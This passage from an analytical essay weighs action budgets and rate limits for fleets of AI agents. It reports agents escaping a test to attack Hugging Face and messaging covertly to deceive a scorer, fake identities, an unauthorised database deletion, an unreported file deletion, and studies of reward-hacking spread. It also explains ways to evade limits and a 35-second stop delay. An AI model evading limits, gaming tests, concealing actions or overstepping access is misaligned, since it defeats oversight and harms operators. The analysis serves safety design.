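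Both sides then added more warheads. By the mid-1970s, 550 of the American land-based missiles carried three warheads each and the other 504 carried one, so 1,054 launchers held 2,154 warheads. At sea, the US Navy fitted 496 launch tubes with missiles that carried about ten warheads each, for a total of nearly 5,000. The Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with several warheads in the middle of the decade, and later versions of its largest, the SS-18, carried up to ten.

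SALT I didn't cause all of this. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, before the agreement, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. But SALT I didn't restrict the practice, and once neither side could add launchers, putting more warheads on each one was the obvious way to expand.

The negotiators counted launchers largely because satellites could see them. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so the 1991 START treaty assigned each type of missile an agreed number. New START, signed in 2010, instead counted the warheads actually on each missile and allowed up to 18 inspections a year to check them, for which each side had to let the other's inspectors into some of its most secret bases. But the treaty still counted a bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

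An action budget could use either method. If an email tool can address up to 50 people per call, the developer could count every call as 50. The developer wouldn't need access to the message, but would count 50 units against an operator for writing to one customer. Counting the actual recipients is fairer, and it is easy for email. The agreed number would be more useful for tools whose effects the developer can't see.

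The catch limit for Pacific halibut encouraged boat owners to pack more fishing into each day of the season. A joint US–Canadian commission set a limit on the total catch for each area every year, and closed the season when the fleet reached it. No boat had its own limit, so each owner had a reason to catch fish before the others did. Owners bought larger and faster boats and more gear, and crews fished around the clock.

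The season in British Columbia shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. The catch was larger by then, so the fleet was landing more than 10 times as much fish per day. Off much of Alaska, the season was down to two or three 24-hour openings a year by the early 1990s. Crews went out in dangerous weather because they couldn't afford to miss a day, and processors had to freeze most of a year's fish at once.

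British Columbia introduced individual quotas in 1991, and Alaska followed in 1995. Each holder could catch a share of the total at any time in a season of about eight months, which ended most of the rush. But officials had to check what each boat landed, and fishers had a new reason to throw back small fish that would use up their quota. Governments gave most of the shares to people who had fished before, so newcomers had to buy or lease them. The fleet shrank and many crew members lost work.

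A limit on agents' running time would probably fail the way short halibut seasons did. If each agent could run for only an hour a day, operators would look for faster agents that did more in that hour. An action budget shared first come, first served also resembles the halibut season. Guaranteeing each operator a share would end the rush to use the budget, as it did for halibut.

### Relabelling

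Relabelling is attractive whenever a rule treats two similar things very differently. The United States charges a 25% import duty on cargo vans but only 2.5% on passenger vehicles, a difference of $4,500 on a $20,000 van. From 2009 to 2013, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats fitted, declared them as passenger vehicles, and then removed the seats from many of them before selling them as cargo vans.

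US customs officials decided in 2013 that these were cargo vans, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. Ford settled a further case for $365 million in 2024 without admitting liability. The officials won by looking at what the vans were for instead of what they looked like at the port, but the dispute lasted over a decade.

When India exempted orders near the current price from a charge, trading firms did something similar by legally moving their orders into the exempt price range. With agents, the risk is greatest when the operator or the model chooses the label. Either could use a tool called "customer reply" to send advertisements as easily as answers.

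The countermeasure is to classify an action by facts that somebody else recorded. For example, a mail server can check whether the recipient has written to the company before, whatever the agent calls its message. This check would still miss an advertisement inside a genuine reply, so someone would have to read a sample of the replies, which takes time and reduces privacy. Mohammadi's simulation, covered in the next section, gives an idea of how much damage false labels can do.

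### Changing channel and multiplying identities

Lawmakers expanded the US law on structuring over time to close gaps in it. The 1986 version covered banks and other financial institutions. According to the U.S. Code, Congress extended it in 1992 to cash that people carry or send across the border, and in 2001 to cash payments at ordinary businesses, such as car dealers. Each extension also brought more honest people under the rules.

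In July 2026, during the test from which OpenAI agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board that their developer hadn't approved. They were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Unlike the break-in, the messages weren't external actions, but a counter on approved message tools would have recorded none of them.

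The operator can block every route except the ones it counts, as with scripts that send their own email. This is safer than listing forbidden routes, because nobody has to think of them all in advance. But someone has to review each website or service that an employee wants unblocked.

Using several identities is a way round any limit that applies to each person or account. In a US case from the early 1980s, a defendant used several false names to turn $185,200 in cash into 21 cashier's cheques from 11 banks, an average of about $8,800 each. Adding up the purchases under each name would not have revealed the total. US law now requires banks to identify anyone who buys such cheques with $3,000 or more in cash, which inconveniences honest buyers and shuts out some who lack documents.

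The email and text message limits discussed earlier face the same problem when an organisation splits its account or spreads its texts over many numbers. Models can invent identities too. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the creation of fake identities among the model's unsanctioned activities. The institute tested the OpenAI model only in simulations, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

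Opening extra accounts doesn't raise a budget that covers a whole model, but a developer could raise its total by releasing more models. If a law allowed each model 20,000 emails a day, a developer could sell two nearly identical models under different names and get 40,000. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting one budget for all of a developer's models, but then a developer with many useful models would get the same budget as a developer with only one.

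### Who is doing the evading?

An operator that evades a limit usually wants to save money or reach more people. The developer can respond with contract terms, a fine or account closure. A user can also tell an agent to break a rule that its operator meant to follow, and the operator may then be the first to be harmed.

These penalties have little effect on a model, which may also evade a limit without trying to escape control. Suppose an operator tells an agent to notify 300 customers, and the email tool refuses after 200. An agent that looks for another way to reach the last 100 is doing what the operator asked, but it has still broken the limit. With models, the useful responses are to block the other routes, monitor for attempts and improve the training.

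The pattern of cases can help a developer tell whether the operator or the model is responsible. If one operator's agents keep sending advertisements as replies, the operator's instructions are the most likely cause. If agents at fifty unrelated operators start doing it in the week after a model update, the developer should check the model first.

Training a model not to evade a count risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in ways nobody intended. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that this happens because developers train models on measures that only partly track what people want. A count of actions likewise only partly measures possible harm. A model rewarded for finishing its work within a limit of 100 emails could learn to send fewer emails, or it could learn to put more recipients on each one.

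### How often agents cheat

The safety company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

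| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, though smaller gaps may be. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a business interest in the subject.

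Gray Swan did not test action budgets. A model that cheats often in these scenarios would plausibly be more willing to get round a limit, especially since one kind of cheating was crossing a boundary, but nobody has measured that. If the cheating rates also applied to action budgets, even the lowest would matter in a large fleet. In 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 runs with cheating, and 62.8% would mean 6,280.

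### How cheating spreads

That arithmetic assumes that each agent behaves as it would alone. Vaid (2026) found that agents behave differently in groups, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*. The study consists of 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

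Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, although the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and didn't receive the sentence.

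Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. One explanation is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record showed one cheater and its code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

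Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment that kept agents in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

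Models differed here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Vaid didn't test action budgets either. Every task was a programming problem that agents couldn't pass without cheating, and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An email limit creates a similar conflict only when an agent can't finish its work within the limit. The results are still a good reason to test budgets on groups of agents, because a model that respects a limit when working alone might not after seeing another agent get round it.

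They also suggest some precautions. If agents share a record of completed work, an email sent through an uncounted route would appear there as a success that others could copy. An operator could check the work against the mail server's log before marking it as complete. The operator could also keep details of any evasion out of the shared record, although Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. An agent that can't finish within the limit needs an easy way to say so and have the task recorded as properly closed.

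### Broad and narrow categories

All of these patterns are harder to use when a limit covers a broad category. Suppose a shop's agents normally send 900 delivery notices, 80 replies and 20 advertisements a day. If the limit is 1,000 messages of any kind, by any channel, nobody gains by calling an advertisement a reply or sending it as a text. But if a storm delays 3,000 deliveries, the limit will leave at least 2,000 customers without a notice that day.

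A limit of 20 advertisements that exempted everything else would let all 3,000 notices through. An agent could also add an advertisement to every notice, and the counter would still show zero.

The shop could use both, with a strict limit of 20 on advertisements and a loose limit of 5,000 on all messages. The notices would go out after the storm, and an agent that disguised its advertisements could send at most 5,000 of them. Raising the loose limit makes it less likely to block useful messages in an emergency, but also lets an agent send more disguised advertisements on ordinary days.

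## Would fewer actions mean less harm?

Fewer actions mean less harm when each one can do only a little damage, as with unwanted emails or small payments, but limiting their number offers almost no protection when a single action can be catastrophic. For a popular model, a limit high enough for ordinary use also allows a large harmful campaign. A limit that weights each action by its likely loss can work better, and did in a simulation of purchasing agents. However, it failed in most runs when agents mislabelled their actions or when many purchases went wrong together.

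### The most harm a limit allows

The harm from one kind of action is at most the limit (B) times the most harm that a single such action can do (h). The table shows this maximum for four invented limits.

| Kind of action | Daily limit (B) | Most harm from one action (h) | Most harm in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted but harmless email | 20,000 | One minute of the reader's time | 333 hours |
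| Payment of up to $5 | 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 |
| Payment of any size | 10 | Everything in the account | Everything in the account |
| Deletion of a database | 1 | All the company's records | All the company's records |

A lower limit reduces the possible harm in the first two rows. In the last two, only a limit of zero would.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with backups held by the same cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single request and the outage lasted 30 hours. A limit of one deletion a day would not have prevented it, just as a limit of one release would not have prevented CrowdStrike's faulty update or the malicious package on PyPI.

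Reducing h often helps more than reducing B. If each payment is capped at $5,000, ten payments can lose at most $50,000 instead of everything in the account. If an agent that can delete a database can't access the backups, the worst outcome is the time and work of restoring the data.

Emails are harder to fit into the table, because two that look alike can do very different amounts of harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as someone trustworthy, with reported losses of $215.8 million, or about $1,130 per complaint. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate or hack a business contact to get a company to send them money, had about an eighth as many complaints (24,768) but 14 times the losses ($3.05 billion), or about $123,000 per complaint.

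Losses per complaint aren't the same as losses per email, and many victims never complain. But phishing emails usually go out in bulk, so the gap in losses per email is probably even wider. An agent that sent a few well-researched false invoices could do more damage than one that sent thousands of crude phishing emails, while using far less of the limit.

A limit can also work much better than the bound suggests when actions are harmless alone and do harm only by overloading something. Suppose a website can handle 1,000 bookings a minute and crashes at the 1,001st. Any booking could be the one that crashes it, so h has to be the harm done by a crash, and B × h greatly overstates the danger. A limit of 900 bookings a minute would prevent a crash if nobody else were using the site.

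### Which actions the limit blocks

B × h is the maximum harm. The actual harm depends on which actions the limit stops. Suppose agents try to send 30,000 emails in a day, of which 300 are fraudulent, and the limit is 20,000. If the fraudulent emails are spread evenly through the day, about 200 of them are sent. If they all go out in the first hour, all 300 are sent, and the 10,000 emails that the limit blocks are legitimate. Some of those might be medical reminders or warnings about the fraud.

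People also adapt to a limit by giving up their least valuable actions first. A shop would drop its newsletter before its invoices, and a criminal would presumably keep the most profitable frauds. Cutting the number of emails by a third could therefore reduce the harm by much less than a third.

### How a rate limit buys time

If agents can take at most r actions a second and it takes T seconds to stop them, they can take at most r × T actions before they are stopped. With a daily budget, they also can't take more actions than remain in the budget.

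OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At 100 actions a second, agents could take about 3,500 more actions in that time.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the 35-second delay. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When the job next asks the model for output, the software checks whether it still has permission. The system stores these permissions temporarily, so it can take up to 35 seconds to recognise that a permission has ended. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

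Control Room covers research rather than OpenAI's public products, which have separate arrangements for shutting models down, so the same figure may not apply to agents that businesses use. Control Room also works by stopping the model's output, so a program that an agent had already started might keep sending emails. A gateway that blocked outgoing emails would stop those too.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system triggers the job's shutdown. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on September 20 in which an agent in training reached the internet without permission. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours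 after the alert.

That was one agent sending questions to a chatbot, so it probably took few actions. The table shows how many actions a fleet could take over similar periods if it acted as fast as its limits allowed.

| Limits in force | 35 seconds | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actions a second | 3,500 | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| 100 a second and 20,000 a day | 3,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
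| 1 a second and 20,000 a day | 35 | 900 | 9,000 |

At 100 actions a second, the daily budget makes no difference in the first 35 seconds, but it prevents 880,000 actions over two and a half hours. Limiting the rate to one action a second gives staff about five and a half hours, instead of 200 seconds, to respond before the fleet uses up its budget. But it also slows legitimate bursts of activity. A shop would take an hour to warn 3,600 customers about a dangerous product.

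Extra time helps only if harm builds up gradually and someone notices it. The founder of PocketOS, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said the deletion took nine seconds. A 35-second halt would have come too late, and no rate limit prevents harm done by a single action. A criminal could also send 200 fraudulent emails a day for months without approaching either limit.

### A large total can hide a harmful campaign

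Suppose a model's agents normally send 50 million legitimate emails a day, and the developer sets a limit of 60 million to allow for busy days. A criminal then uses the model to send one million fraudulent emails. The total rises to only 51 million, so the limit blocks none of them, and it wouldn't block a campaign of 10 million either.

The most serious weakness of a budget for a whole model may be that the developer has to leave room for ordinary variation, which is enormous for a popular model. If legitimate use averages 50 million emails a day and varies by 5%, or 2.5 million, an extra million harmful emails wouldn't stand out.

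A tighter limit would hurt honest users before it stopped the criminal. If the limit were 50.5 million and the criminal sent the million emails early in the day, they would all get through, and the counter would block the last 500,000 legitimate ones. On a Sunday when agents had only 40 million legitimate emails to send, the same limit would leave room for another 10.5 million.

A limit on the total would still stop a fault that produced as many actions as ordinary use. If an error made agents send every email ten times, the limit would cut the resulting 500 million emails to 60 million. That would be a great improvement, but if the ten copies of each email went out in a row, 54 million of the 60 million sent would be duplicates.

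### Smaller limits inside the total

The developer can address this objection by adding limits for each operator and each kind of action. An email then has to fit within every limit that applies to it. Mohammadi's proposed nested budgets work the same way, because the software reserves from all of them or none.

Suppose 100,000 operators each send 500 of the 50 million emails, and the developer limits each operator to 1,000 a day. A criminal with one account can send at most 1,000 emails a day. Sending a million in a day would take 1,000 new accounts, or 2,000 hijacked ones that were already sending 500 each. The operators' limits add up to 100 million, but the overall limit of 60 million still applies.

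Now suppose one million of the 50 million actions are first emails to strangers, an average of ten per operator. The developer could limit these to 20 a day for each operator and 1.2 million a day for all operators combined. A campaign spread over many operators' accounts could then add only 200,000 first emails to the usual million.

Unlike a limit on the total, these limits require the developer to know which operator is responsible for each email and whether the recipient is a stranger. With five kinds of email, the 100,000 operators would need 500,000 separate limits. A retailer that sends three million emails a day needs a limit above three million, so a campaign of several hundred thousand could go unnoticed among its ordinary emails. One operator's unused allowance may also be unavailable to another operator that needs it.

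Limits on each operator also do little about a fault in the model itself. Suppose an update makes agents send ten harmful emails per operator, or a million across all 100,000 operators. Each operator's total rises only from 500 to 510. If the emails go to strangers, each operator reaches but doesn't exceed its limit of 20, and only the combined limit of 1.2 million stops most of the extra emails. None of these limits stops harmful emails to existing customers.

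Model-wide limits are most useful when they apply to narrow, risky kinds of action. But narrow categories also give operators and models a reason to relabel their actions to avoid the limits.

### A simulation of 50 purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler tested shared budgets in September 2026 with a simulated company. Random numbers, not language models, determined when agents bought something, how much they spent and how much the company could recover.

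The company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent can spend up to $50,000 per order and has a limit on how often it can buy. Half the orders are under about $15,000. The company is willing to lose $250,000 in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps.

On an ordinary day, the agents propose about 25 purchases. Then a supplier's prices jump, and for 50 steps each agent becomes 100 times as likely to buy. The agents propose about 125 purchases during this burst. Each purchase may be a sensible response to the price jump, but together they commit far more money than anyone at the company has approved.

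The company recovers three quarters of an order's price on average, for example through refunds or cancellation, and loses the rest. Each order uses an amount of the shared budget equal to 52% of its price, which the loss should exceed only one time in 20. The company therefore loses an average of $3,750 on a $15,000 order, but the order uses $7,800 of the budget. The software refuses any order that would take the total budget used above $250,000.

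#### The main result

The researchers ran the simulation 300 times. With limits only on each agent, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in every run and averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about $120,000. This average was about half the budget because the charges were about twice the average loss.

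The difference grew with the number of agents. Limits on each agent were safe with ten agents, but with 200 agents losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance, and with 1,000 they reached 48 times the tolerance, or $12 million. The shared budget kept losses near $120,000 at every size.

Most of that growth is simple arithmetic. The fleet of 1,000 is 20 times as large as the fleet of 50, and its losses are 20 times as large, because the researchers kept the tolerance at $250,000. A real company that expanded this much might deliberately accept larger losses.

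The researchers also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the company's losses reach the tolerance. It worked almost perfectly when loss data arrived immediately, keeping losses to 1.03 times the tolerance. When the data arrived 50 steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, nearly as bad as having no shared control. The burst lasted only 50 steps, so most of the damage was done by the time the data arrived. This is good evidence for checking a budget before each action instead of reacting to harm afterwards.

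#### What the budget blocked

The shared budget allowed all the ordinary purchases before the burst but only roughly 18 of the 125 purchases (14%) during it. Once the burst had used up the budget, the agents also couldn't make ordinary purchases until the budget was renewed. The study doesn't estimate how much the company lost by missing these ordinary purchases, so it shows that the budget reduced one kind of loss but not whether the company was better off overall.

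A larger budget would have allowed more of the burst, but with a budget of twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Approving exceptions worked better. When a separate authority could approve up to 50 more purchases, 93% of the purchases after the burst went ahead. The extra purchases added $75,000 to the possible losses, which the system recorded separately as approved. For a company this size, 50 approvals a day seems manageable.

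Limiting how much of the shared budget each group of agents could use also helped. In one test, a misbehaving group used so much that another group could do only 48% of its normal work. Limiting each group to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.

In another test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting one transfer into many small ones. The limits on each agent let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer, because two payments of $5,000 use up as much of the budget as one of $10,000. Limiting each participant to 5% of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000.

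An attacker who spread the attack over three periods did better. The budget was renewed at the start of each period, and 72% of the attack got through. Adding a limit of 1.5 times the tolerance for all three periods together either stopped ordinary work or made no difference. A budget that renews every day will probably always be weak against slow harm, unless someone investigates why agents keep using it up.

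#### When the prices were wrong

The shared budget limits the charges, but it limits actual losses only if the charges are accurate. The researchers therefore introduced errors into the charges to see what would happen.

| What went wrong | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges were half the proper level | 32% |
| Colluding agents falsely labelled transfers as refundable | 77% |
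| The burst also reduced how much the company could recover | 59% |
| The same, with corrected charges after five steps | 39% |

False labels did the most damage. Refundable transfers have a low charge, so agents that labelled non-refundable transfers as refundable could move about $1 million. Mohammadi proposes that the software work out the label itself from the tool, the service that receives the request and the receipt. If it can't determine the label, it should use the highest charge that might apply. This would block some harmless actions, but it would remove the easiest way to cheat. Somebody would still have to keep the list of labels accurate.

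In the third row, nobody cheated, but the price jump that made all the agents buy also made their purchases harder to recover, so the company lost an average of 75% of each order's price instead of 25%. The software still charged only 52% of the price to the budget. If purchases like these used up the whole $250,000, the company would lose about $360,000 on average while its records showed it was within budget.

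Raising the charges after the burst began helped only if it happened almost immediately. Raising them after ten steps was no better than doing nothing. The agents proposed an average of 2.5 purchases per step during the burst, or 25 in ten steps, so they had probably used most of the remaining budget by then.

Charging too much is safer but can halt work. When the charges were four times the proper level, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. The company would at least notice this error, whereas charges that are too low cause no trouble until losses occur.

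The study leaves out several problems a real system would have. The researchers knew the correct charges because they designed the simulation, but a company would have to estimate them. The speed test of the budget software also used only one computer and kept no permanent record of reservations. The software could handle a few hundred thousand reservations a second, far more than needed for 50 million emails a day, or about 579 a second, but a system that saved every reservation on several computers would be slower.

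### Do real agents act together?

The purchasing results depend on many agents acting at the same time. Mohammadi examined recorded runs from two public benchmarks to check whether real agents do this.

The benchmark τ-bench had 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times. The researchers treated the attempts at each task as a small fleet and recorded which external actions the agents took, such as a refund or a cancellation. They then shuffled the actions between tasks to see how often agents would agree by chance. The actual agreement was much higher. An agent's actions depended mainly on its task and much less on which agent was doing it.

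This isn't very surprising, since two agents asked to process the same refund should both process it. The other benchmark, AgentDojo, is a better test because its agents had different tasks. The 84% average for hidden instructions mentioned earlier comes from AgentDojo and covers 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each. But someone had written each instruction to cause a particular action, so the result is better evidence about attacks than about ordinary events such as a price jump.

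*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports a case from outside a benchmark, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. Agents in that test had been exchanging messages, so they may have coordinated instead of independently reaching the same decision.

Both kinds of evidence make it risky to assume that agents will act independently. The budget failed in 59% of runs because the agents' losses were also worse than usual at the same time, and neither kind of evidence shows that this would happen. It seems plausible for purchases, because a supplier facing a rush of cancellations may stop giving refunds, but the benchmarks didn't measure it.

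### Prices or plain counts?

In a mix of refundable and final purchases, the priced budget let agents complete purchases worth 1.8 times as much as under a limit on total purchase price, which treated a refundable $10,000 order and a final one as equally risky. The purchases were worth 1.7 times as much as under the best alternative that charged every kind of purchase at the same rate, but only 1.2 times as much when the kinds of purchase were more alike.

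Mohammadi didn't simulate an action budget, so these figures don't measure how much better a priced budget is, but the harm bound allows a rough comparison. An agent can spend up to $50,000 on an order, so an action budget would have to allow at most five orders a day to guarantee a loss of no more than $250,000. The agents need about 25 orders on an ordinary day, and the priced budget has room for about 32 orders of $15,000 each. For purchases, where the amount at risk is visible and varies widely, a priced budget is clearly better.

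A limit on the number of actions becomes more attractive when nobody can estimate the loss an action might cause, as with most emails. Even the FBI's figures for past crimes are incomplete. Its total for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, normally leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no amount. A developer that relied on these figures would underestimate the losses from an agent's actions. Some harms, such as a leak of medical records, also have no obvious dollar value. Mohammadi suggests keeping separate budgets for money, data and other kinds of harm, but didn't test this.

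The irreversibility scores that Sahoo proposes for military agents fall in between. A database query that changes nothing scores 0, and transmitting permission to fire a weapon scores 1. Regulators would set minimum standards for the scoring, and the agencies that buy the system would check the scores. The scores don't require a forecast for each action, so they would be easier to audit than a price.

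The score measures how hard an action is to undo, not how much harm it does. A birthday greeting can't be unsent, so it might score 1, the same as permission to fire a weapon. To be useful for ordinary business, the scale would need to measure harm as well. Mohammadi adds that summing scores suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large fleet whose losses may be connected.

Limiting the number of actions still requires some estimate of their harm. Someone who sets a limit of 20,000 emails has to estimate how much harm 20,000 emails could do, and if the estimate is too low, agents can do too much damage without exceeding the limit. But the developer makes that judgment once for each kind of action, in advance, and can publish it for others to criticise, whereas a budget that weights each action by its estimated harm requires a new judgment every time.

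The same business could use both. An online shop might let its agents approve refunds until they had used up a priced budget, and cap the number of first emails they send to strangers. The limit on deleting the customer database would be zero unless a person approved the deletion.
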